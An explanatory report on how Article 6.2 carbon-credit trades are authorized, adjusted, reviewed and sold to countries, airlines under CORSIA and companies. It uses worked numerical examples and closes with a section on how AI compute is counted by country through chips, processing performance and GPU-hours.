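Host countries have good reasons to want some freedom to change or withdraw authorizations. A later government may find that its predecessor sold too much, or that a project's owner falsified the data. Article 6.2 also leaves authorization to each country, and the expert reviewers are not allowed to judge whether it was appropriate. A host that could never withdraw an authorization might decide to authorize very little.

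Buyers pay for the authorization as well as the emission cut, so a revocation can destroy most of a credit's value. An investor who can't rule out revocation will offer less or decline to invest.

A host's freedom to revoke authorization can lower the price of its credits. Suppose, using made-up prices, that an authorized credit is worth 50 dollars to a buyer and an unauthorized one 10 dollars. If the buyer sees a 20 percent chance of revocation, the credit is worth 42 dollars (80 percent of 50 plus 20 percent of 10). At 8 dollars less per credit, A gives up 40 million dollars on 5 million credits.

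That could still be a good deal for A. Without the right to revoke, A would have to insulate buildings for 350 million dollars if it needed the wind farm's cut for its own target. A 20 percent chance of that is an expected cost of 70 million. By keeping the right, A saves more on average than it loses on the price, and the buyer pays a price that reflects the risk. This works only if the buyer knows about the risk when it pays. If A sells at 50 dollars and revokes without warning, the buyer bears the whole loss, and A's next project will probably fetch a lower price.

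The Baku settlement follows the same logic. A host may keep a right to change the authorization, but it has to state in advance when and how it can do so. The adopted text requires changes to follow the authorization's terms, where the draft used only "should". If an authorization has no terms on changes, the natural reading is that the host can't make any.

The decision doesn't limit what a host may write into the terms of an authorization. A clause allowing changes "if the national interest requires it" would probably satisfy the rule but give the buyer almost no protection. Buyers have to read the terms and refuse bad ones, which is easier for the Swiss government than for a small company buying through a broker.

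### Authorizing UN credits after issuance

The UN mechanism's registry marks each credit as authorized or unauthorized at issuance. Decision 6/CMA.6, also from Baku, lets the host government later authorize a credit that it had at first kept for its own target, but only while the project's participants still hold the credit and before anyone has transferred it into or out of the registry.

This restriction prevents a credit's status from changing after it has reached a buyer. A company might have bought an unauthorized credit cheaply to support the host country's own target, and late authorization would let the company sell that credit to an airline.

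The host must adjust as if it had authorized the credits when the registry issued them. Suppose the wind farm earns 5 million UN credits that A hasn't authorized, and 4.65 million are left after the deductions for the Adaptation Fund and for cancellation. If A authorizes those 4.65 million a year later, it has to add the full 5 million tonnes to its balance, including the tonnes that have already left the project's account. (The Baku decision exempts projects in the least developed countries and small island states from the Adaptation Fund levy, so the figures would differ there.)

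Governments asked the mechanism's Supervisory Body to consider whether late authorization needs a time limit. A limit would help governments plan, because every unauthorized credit still in a project's account could later add to the host's balance.

### How much of the system exists

The infrastructure has fallen well behind the timetable that governments set in Sharm el-Sheikh.

| Part | Original date | State at 31 October 2025 |
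|---|---|---|
| International registry | 2024 | The secretariat was still choosing a supplier |
| Reporting platform | First version by June 2025 | An interim website was running, but there was no money to commission the full platform |
| Article 6 database | First version by June 2025 | The secretariat had drafted the technical requirements |
| Consistency check | Part of the database | A tool for checking the format of the tables was ready, and work on comparing their contents was about to begin |
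| Standards for connecting registries | No fixed date | The secretariat had produced four drafts |

A year after Baku, the automatic comparison that would have caught the missing half-million tonnes was not yet running. Governments could file reports through the interim website, and anyone could read them there, along with the authorizations and the list of cooperative approaches. The secretariat had also published rules for using the international registry and its issuing service before either existed.

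The secretariat planned to have an interim registry with core features ready by the end of 2025 or early in 2026. The first deadline had slipped by more than a year, so the plan alone is weak evidence that the registry opened on time. In late 2026 it is safest to rely on the interim website and any registries the trading countries run. The Article 6.4 mechanism's own registry was also late, and in Baku governments urged the secretariat to speed it up.

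The main obstacle is a lack of money. In the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* on the Belém session of November 2025, governments noted the state of the infrastructure "with concern". The secretariat was $8 million short for its work on Article 6.2 in 2024 and 2025 and needed an estimated $14.1 million for the next two years, while B pays $250 million for one year of the wind farm's emission cuts. The secretariat's work depends on voluntary contributions, and governments put stable funding on the agenda for November 2026.

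The delay has probably done little harm to the accounts so far, because there is little to compare. By 15 November 2025, 14 Parties had filed 24 authorizations, but only four had filed a yearly table, and one person could check those with a spreadsheet in an afternoon. Checking by hand won't be practical once dozens of countries are trading and a single block of ITMOs may pass through several registries before somebody uses it.

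## Airlines and companies as buyers

Comparing two countries' tables works only when governments report both sides of the trade. An airline or a steelmaker has no NDC, keeps no national emissions balance and reports no trades to the UNFCCC. When it buys tonnes from a wind farm in country A, only country A has an entry to make.

### How airlines come to need credits

Airlines buy credits because of CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, adopted in 2016. ICAO is responsible for emissions from international flights, while the Paris Agreement covers domestic flights, according to an ICAO statement in ATC News' *COP 31* (2026). The advisory firm Climate Focus (2026) calls the scheme's goal "modest by design" because airlines may increase their emissions as long as they offset the growth.

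ICAO compares the sector's emissions each year with a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85 percent of the 2019 level. The growth factor is the share of emissions above the baseline, and each airline multiplies its own emissions by it to find how much it must offset. If covered flights emit 120 million tonnes against a baseline of 100 million, the factor is one sixth, and an airline that emits 30 million tonnes must offset 5 million, even if its own emissions fell that year.

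An airline can reduce its offsetting obligation by using cleaner fuels that meet ICAO's criteria. It covers the rest by buying and cancelling credits from crediting programmes that ICAO has approved. The pilot phase from 2021 to 2023 created no obligations because the pandemic had reduced air travel. The first obligations cover 2024 to 2026, and airlines have until 31 January 2028 to cancel the credits (Barata, Ramirez Ballagas and colleagues, *CORSIA at a crossroads*, 2026). The scheme covers only routes between participating states, which will number 134 from 2027 (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026*, 2026).

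### Why one entry is enough

Suppose the airline buys all 5 million tonnes from A's wind farm, and B buys nothing.

| (million tonnes) | Emitted | Entry | After the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (host) | 100 | +5 | 105 |
| Country B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Both countries | 160 | +5 | 165 |
| Airline | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| Total | 190 | 0 | 190 |

The two national balances add up to 165 million tonnes, although the countries emitted only 160 million. The airline subtracts the extra 5 million in its CORSIA account, so the figures agree once the airline is included. No government needs to subtract anything, because no national total included the airline's emissions.

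This makes mistakes easy to miss. If A forgot its entry, the national balances would add up to 160 million tonnes, exactly what the two countries emitted. The same would happen if A made its entry but B also subtracted the 5 million tonnes because the airline has its headquarters there. In both cases, someone who checked only the national figures would find nothing wrong, but the total including the airline would be 185 million tonnes instead of 190 million. When countries sell to airlines, their balances should exceed their emissions by the amount the airlines used.

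The sum also depends on keeping international flights out of national targets. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that, from 2029, the EU's emissions trading system should also cover flights that leave the European Economic Area and land within 5,000 kilometres of a central European hub. An airline flying from Frankfurt to Cairo could then need both an EU allowance and a CORSIA credit for the same tonne of carbon dioxide. ICAO objected to this "double charging", though the Commission's plan would deduct the cost of CORSIA from the EU charge. Charging twice for the same emissions would lead to double counting of reductions only if the EU included these flights in its own target and counted the airlines' credits toward it, while the airlines also used those credits under CORSIA.

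### Choosing the moment of first transfer

For sales to airlines and companies, a host can pick authorization, issuance, or use or cancellation as the trigger, and its choice can change how much it adds as well as when. Suppose A authorizes 5 million tonnes of verified cuts, the project's owner pays the crediting programme to issue only 4 million credits, and airlines cancel 3 million of them before the authorization runs out. A adds 5 million tonnes if the trigger is authorization, 4 million if it is issuance, and 3 million if it is use or cancellation.

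| First transfer | A adds (million tonnes) | Airlines use | Added but never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Issuance | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Use or cancellation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If A pays 70 dollars a tonne for replacement cuts, choosing authorization costs it 140 million dollars for tonnes that no airline used. The climate benefits if A still meets its target, but A's finance ministry probably didn't intend to pay for that. Choosing issuance halves this cost. It also gives A a definite figure from a registry, which authorization may not, because a government can authorize a project's cuts before they happen.

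Cancellation avoids the waste but can come late. An airline can cancel a credit for a 2024 cut as late as January 2028, over a year after A's first report of its 2024 balance is due.

Cancellation is also the choice that depends most on someone telling the host it has happened. The Baku decision makes the host responsible for finding out, but the UNFCCC text doesn't prescribe how, and it binds governments rather than airlines or crediting programmes. A would be wise to make notification a condition of its authorization.

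A could also look up the credits in the programme's registry. Under ICAO's *Appendix A Supplementary Information* (2026), the registry should show whether a credit has been cancelled, along with its country of origin and vintage. Some programmes already have procedures for reporting changes to authorizations. Climate Action Reserve's *Policy Memo Host Country Authorization Changes* (2024) provides for notices to the project's developer, the holders of the credits, the host, the UNFCCC and ICAO when a host changes or revokes an authorization. A similar notice after each cancellation would give A the information it needs for its entry.

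The deadline governments added in Baku can clash with the airlines' timetable. A host country must record the first transfer of a 2030 cut by the end of 2031. If CORSIA keeps its present interval between the end of a period and the cancellation deadline, airlines will have until January 2034 to settle their obligations for 2030 to 2032. A host that defines first transfer as cancellation therefore needs to set a cancellation deadline well before the airlines' own, and an airline may be unable to use a 2030 credit in 2033. Airlines also have to check each purchase separately, because a host must apply one definition of first transfer within a cooperative approach but can use a different one for another approach.

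### What if the host never makes its entry?

An airline can't take back a credit it has cancelled, and A may not report the adjustment until months or years later. ICAO therefore asks for proof about the host as well as about the project. ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026) lists the conditions for each programme. For cuts made from 2021 onward, the entries for the pilot phase show how far the proof can vary:

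- For credits from the American Carbon Registry, the host must authorize their use in CORSIA and attest that it will avoid double claiming.
- Gold Standard must also verify that the host has made the adjustment, or approve a guarantee that covers the credits.
- Climate Action Reserve must verify that the adjustment already appears in the host's transparency report.

The Gold Standard entry can't be meant to require both the verified adjustment and the guarantee, although its wording does, because once the adjustment is verified there is no risk left to insure. A guarantee lets the airline use the credit before the host country reports, and someone other than the airline bears the loss if the host breaks its promise. Waiting for the report is safer for the accounts, but few credits would then reach airlines in time.

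Credits are already scarce. In October 2026 IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated demand for 2024 to 2026 at 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes and the supply of eligible credits at about 43 million, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2*. Barata and colleagues cite a lower demand estimate from ICAO of 100 to 150 million tonnes, which is still more than twice the supply.

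The shortage is mainly one of government letters. OPIS's *Global Eligible Corsia Supply Takes Only a 10th of Pipeline* counted 36.6 million credits that airlines could use, and another 338 million that met ICAO's other criteria but had no letter of authorization from the host. Together they would cover even IATA's highest estimate 1.7 times over. (OPIS describes the letter as a corresponding adjustment. It is only the promise of one.)

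Host countries are issuing letters of authorisation faster than before. According to ATC News' *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026), by August 2026 they had issued 42 letters that met CORSIA's requirements, covering 72 million credits, up from 40 million at the start of the year. Even if programmes issued all 72 million credits, that would meet only 34 to 42 percent of the demand IATA expects.

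Some governments may not have issued letters because they worked out what they would lose by making an adjustment and decided to wait. Others may have no office that can issue letters. Barata and colleagues report that only 14 countries have arrangements for authorization and tracking in place, while another 86 are considering or preparing them, so lack of capacity is probably a large part of the reason letters are missing. Some airlines have nevertheless begun to settle their obligations. Singapore Airlines and Japan Airlines retired significant volumes of credits in early 2026, according to Carbon Direct's *CORSIA Phase 1 credits compliance and what comes next*.

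### The dispute over company claims

Most other companies buy credits voluntarily, to make claims about themselves. Suppose a steelmaker in B emits 5 million tonnes a year, cancels 5 million credits from A's wind farm and calls itself carbon neutral. Should A make an entry?

Opponents of a compulsory adjustment argue that the steelmaker's carbon footprint and A's climate target belong in separate accounts. Company footprints already overlap with national inventories and with each other. The steelmaker's 5 million tonnes are in its own footprint and in B's inventory, and a carmaker that buys the steel may report some of them again as supplier emissions. The overlap is harmless because nobody adds these figures together. The national accounts are also correct without an adjustment, since A reports 100 million tonnes and B reports 60 million, which matches the 160 million the two countries emitted.

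All of that is true, but it doesn't settle whether the steelmaker is carbon neutral. The claim implies that its purchase cut emissions elsewhere by 5 million tonnes. Whether it did depends on what A would have done without the purchase.

| What A would do without the purchase | A's emissions without it | With it, no adjustment | With it and an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet its target of 100 by its own efforts | 100 | 100 | 95 |
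| Miss its target of 100 and do nothing about it | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay easily within a loose target of 120 | 105 | 100 | 100 |

(All figures in million tonnes.)

In the first row, the unadjusted purchase saves A's government money but doesn't lower emissions. The steelmaker has paid for a cut that A would have made anyway, so its claim is false. With an adjustment, A has to cut another 5 million tonnes, and the claim is true. In the other two rows, the purchase lowers emissions by 5 million tonnes with or without an adjustment, because A's target doesn't affect what A does.

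So critics go too far if they call every unadjusted credit worthless. But the steelmaker can't easily find out which row it is in, and a government is unlikely to announce that it doesn't take its own target seriously. A company that wants to claim it has offset its emissions therefore has good reason to insist on an adjustment. The law firm Philip Lee's *Next Generation Corporate Claims Guidance* (2026) takes a similar position, distinguishing claims to have contributed to the host's NDC from claims to have offset emissions, which count the tonnes "to the exclusion of the host country". Under the guidance, a company must know the host's legal position before it makes an offset claim.

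Climate Focus' *Double Claiming and Corresponding Adjustments* considers incentives as well as accounting. If companies could buy only adjusted credits, they would face the same shortage of letters as the airlines, and some projects would get no money. Carbon Pulse's *Voluntary Carbon Market News* (April 2026) noted a new paper arguing that allowing some double claiming could bring corporate finance to underfunded municipal climate projects. That may well be right, and it is a reason to let companies pay for such projects, but they can do so without calling the result an offset.

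A private buyer adds a third tally to the two national ones, as a cloud company's records of chip use would. The airline's emissions are outside both national tallies, so all three can be added up and checked. The steelmaker's emissions are already in B's tally, so adding all three would count its 5 million tonnes twice, even before any credit was sold. A rule for private buyers has to start from whether a national tally already includes the buyer's emissions.

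### Credits that the host keeps counting

Governments took a middle course for the UN crediting mechanism. In decision 7/CMA.4, adopted in Sharm el-Sheikh, they used the name "mitigation contribution" units for credits that the host country hasn't authorized and still counts towards its own target. Buyers can use the units for purposes such as results-based climate finance, in which a funder pays for verified cuts without acquiring them, and carbon pricing schemes inside the host country. The list of uses is open-ended and doesn't expressly stop a company from calling its purchase an offset, although the name makes that claim harder to defend.

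With such units, the steelmaker could truthfully say it had paid for 5 million tonnes of cuts that count towards A's target. It would still report its own 5 million tonnes of emissions in full. A wouldn't have to replace those cuts, so it couldn't oversell.

The weakness is the low price. At the made-up price used earlier for an unauthorized credit, 10 dollars, the units would earn 50 million dollars, but the wind farm's cuts cost 100 million. The wind farm won't be built unless companies pay at least 20 dollars a tonne for the more modest claim or somebody else covers the difference.

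At the start of 2026, neither of the voluntary market's two main standard-setters required an adjustment. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) assesses the quality of credits, and its 2023 framework treats host authorization as an optional label. The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI) sets rules for what companies may claim. Its code treats credits as a contribution on top of a company's own cuts, which puts it closer to the contribution side of the dispute. In August 2024, VCMI revised the evidence that companies must provide about host authorization, a change it describes as non-substantive (VCMI 2025).

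VCMI also planned to accept only credits that carry the ICVCM's quality label or come from the UN mechanism, starting on 1 January 2026, according to Fastmarkets' *VCMI seeing wide support for Claims Code of Practice*. Both categories include credits without an adjustment, so the restriction would improve quality but not address double claiming. ICAO, by contrast, still requires adjustments, so a single project can supply adjusted credits to an airline and unadjusted ones to a steelmaker.

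Mitigation contribution units will probably stay scarce for a while. According to Verra (2026), which runs a large private crediting programme, the UN mechanism had approved only one new method for calculating emission cuts by April 2026, for flaring landfill gas. By then, projects from the Clean Development Mechanism could no longer use their old methods for new cuts.

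## First transfers and first reviews, 2023–2026

Around the turn of 2024, Thailand transferred to Switzerland roughly 1,900 tonnes of emission cuts from electric buses in Bangkok, the first sale of ITMOs from one country to another for use towards an NDC. Ghana followed in July 2025 with about 11,700 tonnes from a cookstove project, also sold to Switzerland. Together the two transfers come to less than 0.3 percent of the 5 million tonnes that A's wind farm saves in a year. They have tested the paperwork but are far too small to affect any country's climate target.

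### What the public could see of the two sales

Thailand and Switzerland both filed initial reports on the Bangkok buses, and the UN platform lists the project as CA0003. But Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) found in April 2026, nine months after the cookstove transfer, that only a Swiss website had information about it. The platform did list Ghana's rice project, so someone checking there for trade between Ghana and Switzerland could easily have concluded that the rice project was the only one.

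This doesn't prove that either government broke the rules. An initial report is normally due by the time of authorization, but a country may send it up to two years later, with its next transparency report, if that is more practical. According to the UNFCCC, the next transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. The yearly table of 2025 trades was due on 15 April 2026, the same month as Carbon Market Watch's analysis, so the sale may have appeared on the platform since.

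Late reporting doesn't by itself make the accounts wrong. If Ghana adds 11,700 tonnes and Switzerland subtracts 11,700, the entries cancel out even if no one else sees them. But until both governments report, an outsider can't tell whether Ghana has made its entry, and a Swiss website can confirm only Switzerland's side of the trade.

### False cuts in correct accounts

Critics have attacked several early projects, mostly because they doubt that the cuts were real. An adjustment is meant to prevent double counting, but it doesn't ensure that a cut is real. In the wind farm example, A emits 100 million tonnes if the cut is real and 105 million if it isn't. B emits 60 million and subtracts 5 million in either case. The table shows the result before A takes any further action to meet its target.

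| The wind farm's cut | A's entry | Emitted by A and B (million tonnes) | Reported by A and B (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Made | 100 + 60 = 160 | 105 + 55 = 160 |
| Real | Missing | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 + 55 = 155 |
| False | Made | 105 + 60 = 165 | 110 + 55 = 165 |
| False | Missing | 105 + 60 = 165 | 105 + 55 = 160 |

Whenever A's entry is missing, the reported total is 5 million tonnes below the actual total. A false cut raises both totals by 5 million tonnes, so they still match if A makes its entry. A is then 10 million tonnes over its target. If it makes up all of that, the climate is no worse off and A bears the cost. If it doesn't, emissions are 5 million tonnes higher than they would have been with a real cut, and comparing the two countries' reports won't reveal the error.

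Switzerland's environment office commissioned a ratings agency, BeZero Carbon, to assess the credits it was buying. BeZero saw a moderately high risk that the Bangkok bus project wasn't additional, meaning that the buses might have run without Swiss money. For the Ghanaian rice project, it found a "very high risk" in the carbon accounting, which makes it likely that the project overstates its emission cuts. These are risk ratings and don't prove that any particular tonne of claimed cuts is false.

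Guyana has drawn heavier criticism. It sells credits for protecting its forests and has no partner country, so its buyers are likely to be airlines and other companies. It uses the TREES standard, which lets a country with a lot of forest and little deforestation set its baseline above its past emissions. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a country's forests released 10 million tonnes a year in the past and the standard allows a baseline of 14 million. If emissions then rise to 12 million, the country earns 2 million credits even though its forests release 2 million tonnes more than before.

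A baseline above past emissions lets a country that has looked after its forests earn credits for continuing. Without one it would earn little, and the pressure to clear the forests may grow. But the Glasgow annex asks for baselines below business as usual, and a baseline above past emissions would not normally seem to qualify. Carbon Market Watch cites an estimate that the method gave Guyana 28.2 million credits too many for 2016 to 2020. Cuts from those years are too old to become ITMOs, so the estimate is evidence about the method but doesn't measure what Guyana has sold under Article 6.

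Guyana also set aside only 5 percent of its credits as insurance in case the forest later burns or is cleared. The standard starts at 25 percent and lowers the share for each mitigating factor, and Guyana claimed all of them.

Cookstoves also raise measurement questions. In *New Rules, Old Questions*, Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026) point out that families may keep using their old stoves alongside the new ones, and that some of the wood they save may be deadwood or may have grown back anyway. The three student researchers were writing about the UN mechanism, whose Supervisory Body approved two new cookstove methods in October 2026. By then, more than 130 civil society groups had called for its credits to be suspended. The same doubts about fuel and stove use apply to Article 6.2 projects, such as the one in Ghana.

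### What the expert reviewers check

The treaty's own check on all this is the technical expert review, described in the UNFCCC's *Article 6 Technical Expert Review*. Governments and international organisations nominate experts, who take a training course and pass an exam. The secretariat then assembles a team of at least two. The team has one leader from a developed country and one from a developing country, neither of whom can have been nominated by the government under review. The same team can't review a country twice in a row.

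Initial reports that arrive within a three-month or six-month window go to review in the following period. The reviewers then apply three tests:

- Is the information complete and transparent, and does it follow the guidance?
- Does it agree with the country's other reports, such as its yearly tables and transparency reports?
- Does it agree with what the partner countries have reported about the same trades?

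The review team also considers the results of the secretariat's automated comparison of yearly tables, although that comparison wasn't running when the first reviews took place. The government can send the team more information during the review and mark it as confidential. At the end, the secretariat publishes the team's findings and recommendations on the platform.

The reviewers aren't allowed to judge the quality of the credits or the strength of any safeguards for local people. According to Carbon Market Watch, they also can't assess whether the information is credible. For the wind farm, they could say that A hadn't explained how it estimated the 105 million tonnes it would have emitted otherwise, but not that the coal plant was going to close anyway.

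This explains the difference between the reviews and BeZero's ratings. For the Ghanaian rice project, the review team wrote that Switzerland hadn't given enough information about conservative baselines. BeZero, which used sources besides the initial report, concluded that the credits themselves were risky. A reader who saw only the review might think that Switzerland just needed to add information to its report.

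A review of AI compute tallies would have the same limit if inspectors could only read two states' declarations. They could check whether the declarations matched, but they would have to visit the data centres, or get data from them, to confirm that the chips existed.

The UNFCCC calls the reviews "facilitative, nonintrusive, and non-punitive". The review team recommends improvements, and if the country ignores them, the next team is supposed to repeat them. Nobody can fine the country or suspend its trading. A government can transfer ITMOs before the review starts and continue after reviewers find problems. The Baku rule on mismatched ITMOs is also only a request.

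### Results up to mid-2026

The first review week ran from 21 to 25 October 2024. The reports were due about four weeks later, but the secretariat published five of them only at the end of May 2025 and did not publicly explain the delay. The five covered Guyana, Switzerland, and Switzerland's partners Ghana, Thailand and Vanuatu.

A sixth report, on Suriname, was still missing in April 2026, almost two years after the country first submitted its draft. Suriname wants to turn results from the UN's main forest protection framework, which is not a market scheme, into ITMOs. Carbon Market Watch suspects that a dispute over this plan is holding up the review. That is plausible, but the secretariat has said only that the internal process was ongoing.

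By then, 20 countries had filed initial reports covering 43 cooperative approaches, up from 17 reports at the end of October 2025. Thirty of the 43 approaches involve Japan. Governments have signed more than a hundred bilateral agreements on carbon trading, but many may be only statements of intent, so their number is a poor guide to how much trading takes place.

All five published reviews found inconsistencies, which under the rules means any failure to meet a reporting requirement. None of the countries had adequately shown how its trading helps it meet its NDC and supports the long-term goals of the Paris Agreement. The reviewers also wanted more information on how each project avoids a net increase in global emissions and respects human rights.

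Later reviews don't seem to have gone better. The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2* covers the review of Palau's initial report, held in Bonn from 8 to 12 December 2025, and brings the number of published reviews to at least six. Carbon Pulse's *SB64* (2026) reported on 15 June that the UN's teams had declared inconsistencies in every review to date.

A failure rate of 100 percent sounds worse than it is, because a single shortcoming makes a report count as inconsistent. Suppose, hypothetically, that a report has to meet 40 requirements and a careful government has a 95 percent chance of explaining each one adequately, independently of the others. Only about 13 percent of such reports would have no findings, and in a batch of five there would be an even chance that every report had at least one inconsistency. The number of inconsistent reports is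 therefore a poor measure of how bad the reports are. The number of findings per report is more informative. Guyana's report fell short on 16 requirements, while the careful government in this example would fall short on two on average.

### Findings about the adjustments themselves

Very few of the findings concern the adjustment. The clearest exception is that governments often didn't fully explain their accounting method. Reviewers also demanded more information on net increases in emissions, which is partly about accounting. But both exaggerated credits and double counting can cause such increases, and the reviewers don't distinguish between the two in their standard wording.

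Carbon Market Watch doesn't report any case in which a host left out its entry or two countries used the same tonne. This is weak evidence that the adjustments work, because the reviews covered initial reports, which describe how a country intends to authorize, track and adjust. Some countries wrote theirs before they had transferred anything. The entries themselves belong in the yearly tables and in an annex to the transparency reports, where a missing adjustment could show up.

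Both sides in the debate tend to conclude more than the published record supports. Governments have often explained their plans badly, and at least two used baselines that don't meet the rules. There has been almost no test yet of whether they will add and subtract the right number of tonnes.

### Early difficulties or a faulty design?

Governments argued over the reviews at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Some considered the inconsistencies normal for the first use of new rules. Others thought the review itself was too weak and wanted to start strengthening it immediately. They proposed a work programme on possible improvements, but it met strong opposition and was left out of the final text.

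Switzerland's review gives some support to the first view. Switzerland sent the reviewers extra information, and on some points they said it was relevant and only asked the government to include it next time. That kind of inconsistency should disappear from later reports. On other points, the reviewers also wanted more detail. On the rice project's fit with Switzerland's own sustainable development goals, they didn't accept the extra information as relevant and asked for something else. Outsiders can't judge any of Switzerland's answers, because what a country tells the reviewers stays confidential unless the country publishes it.

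Two cases fit the second view better. Vanuatu told the reviewers that it was using a method from the Clean Development Mechanism that doesn't require baselines below business as usual. The project's participants planned to replace the method at the end of December 2025, and the reviewers recommended that Vanuatu switch "as soon as possible". The reviewers also wrote that adjustments like those that raised Guyana's baselines "do not constitute a conservative baseline". In both cases the reviewers had found a method that doesn't comply, but they could only recommend a change or ask for more information.

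The missing explanations are probably an early difficulty that will mostly fade as governments learn what the reviewers expect. Experience won't change the lack of any consequence, because it follows from the mandate that governments gave the reviewers. A useful sign will be whether each country's second review repeats the recommendations of the first.

Some governments or traders seem to have the opposite worry, that the reviewers demand too much. At the UN's mid-year climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, a senior UNFCCC official responded to the charge that review teams were wrongly applying the stricter norms of the UN crediting mechanism to trades under Article 6.2. The official said the reviews were fully within bounds, Carbon Pulse reported on 9 June. That response doesn't address Carbon Market Watch's view that the reviewers' mandate is too narrow.

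Negotiators and observers in Bonn also asked how to make the reviews more iterative and better at highlighting major concerns. An iterative review would presumably let a government correct its report before the team publishes its conclusions. That could remove many of the small omissions and make a finding like the one on Guyana's baselines easier to notice.

### Should a bad review stop a trade?

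Carbon Market Watch wants governments to use the 2028 review of the rules to give reviewers more power. It says reviewers should assess the quality of credits as well as the reporting, and the information they receive should be public. It also wants countries to wait until the reviewers have finished before trading credits, and to keep credits from any approach with inconsistencies off the market.

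The argument for this is that a warning issued after the sale can't protect the buyer, and it doesn't help the climate if the buyer uses the tonnes anyway. Switzerland had held the Bangkok ITMOs for well over a year by the time the first reviews appeared.

But the ban would have been drastic if it had applied from the start. Thailand would have had to wait about 17 months, until the end of May 2025, to transfer its 1,900 tonnes. Even then, the ban would have blocked the sale, because the reviewers had found inconsistencies in Switzerland's report on the buses. Every review to date has found problems, so a strict rule would have blocked every approach reviewed so far. It would also have treated a missing paragraph on sustainable development as seriously as an inflated baseline.

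A ban would be more workable if it applied only to serious findings, such as a baseline that breaks the rules or an adjustment that a host hasn't made. It would need reviewers who can rank their findings and a secretariat that can publish them within weeks. Governments would also have to agree to it, but they chose a review without penalties and may see a veto over their trades as interference. Some might prefer to trade outside Article 6.2, where trades aren't reviewed. That risk is real for company purchases but smaller for sales between countries, because a buying country has to use Article 6.2 to subtract the tonnes from its balance.

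Buyers can act sooner than the UN. A government such as Switzerland can commission ratings before it pays, reject credits that score badly, and make payment depend on the host country's yearly table. This needs no new treaty rule, but it relies on the buyer caring about quality even though both sides would save money by not checking it.

### What Belém and Antalya changed

The Belém decision on Article 6.2 was modest and gave the reviewers no new powers. Argus Media's *Cop* (2025) reported that governments urged countries to deal with the inconsistencies reviewers had found, and asked review teams to explain their findings and how to resolve them. The secretariat is to identify where countries need help, particularly on the issues that caused trouble in the first round of reviews. Governments also called for faster work on the registry and database.

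The Parties to the Paris Agreement gave host governments until 30 June 2026, six months longer than the Glasgow rules had allowed, to approve the move of old Clean Development Mechanism projects into the new UN crediting mechanism. The Parties also told the mechanism's Supervisory Body to be more open about how it reaches its decisions and to consult more widely.

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Its main political text, the "Antalya pact", failed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), but governments adopted many other decisions. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) does not list Article 6 among the main items that passed or failed, although it was on the formal agenda. The Belém position may no longer hold, so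 anyone planning a trade would need to check the session's published decisions first.

Governments couldn't agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, so the item goes to the next session. This failure affects the accounts because more uniform targets would remove some of the mismatches between hosts and buyers.

### When the adjustments will first count

On the normal timetable, no country can have completed a final adjustment by December 2026. A country makes that adjustment in the transparency report that shows whether it achieved its NDC. The NDC periods of Switzerland and Ghana both run to the end of 2030, so neither can make its final adjustment before then. Even a country with a 2025 target could wait until the reports due at the end of 2028, because the inventory in a transparency report may be two years old.

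The reports due on 31 December 2026 should contain running entries for the early trades. Readers will then be able to compare Thailand's additions with Switzerland's purchases of the same tonnes, which is a partial test of the accounting. A missing entry would be embarrassing but easy to correct, because the accounts for the period will still be open.

Some of these reports will come late. By 17 November 2026, almost two years after the first deadline, 140 Parties had submitted their first transparency report, according to a draft UNFCCC text from Antalya. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Palau and Vanuatu are among them, so their trading partners could file years before they do.

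The first full test for most countries will come at the end of 2032, when they report on their 2030 targets. A host country must then show a final balance that includes all the tonnes it has sold. The UNFCCC requires the experts to review that report together in one place, though they may review many other reports from home. If country A reports 105 million tonnes against a target of 100 million, the experts can note that its entry is complete and consistent with country B's, but they can't make A cut the extra 5 million.

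## How AI compute is counted by country today

AI compute has no equivalent of the national emissions inventory. No official statistics show how much of it is located in each country or how much each country's firms use. The existing counts come mostly from researchers who collect what cloud companies, governments and newspapers publish.

### Chips, capacity and hours

The simplest way to measure AI compute is to count chips. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. But a new chip can do the work of several old ones, so a total means little without a breakdown by chip model.

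US export law rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The ratings below are based on speeds published by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The last column uses a threshold from a US rule of November 2026.

| Nvidia chip | Launched | TPP (approximate) | Chips needed for 12 million TPP |
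|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 2023 | 15,800 | 760 |

A country with 6,000 V100s would therefore rank above one with 760 H100s by number of chips but tie with it by capacity. TPP is imperfect too, because a chip may do well at one task and badly at another, and memory and networking also affect how fast a model runs.

Compute can be counted as capacity, meaning what the chips could do, or as use, meaning what customers do with them. Cloud companies often bill by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. A data centre with 1,000 chips can supply at most 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. Suppose local firms rent 5 million of these, foreign firms rent 3 million, and the rest go unsold. The host state can count 1,000 chips or 8 million hours, but the user state can only sensibly count its 3 million hours, or convert them into about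 340 chips running all year. Anyone comparing the two states' figures has to decide how to treat the 0.76 million unsold hours.

When researchers can't get figures for chips, they use figures for electricity or buildings instead. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, uses several such measures. The United States has 26 percent of the world's co-location data centres (buildings that rent out space for other firms' servers), nearly 40 percent of their capacity in megawatts, and 50 percent of secure internet servers. China has 11 percent of the centres, 7 percent of the capacity and 1 percent of the servers. None of these measures is specific to AI.

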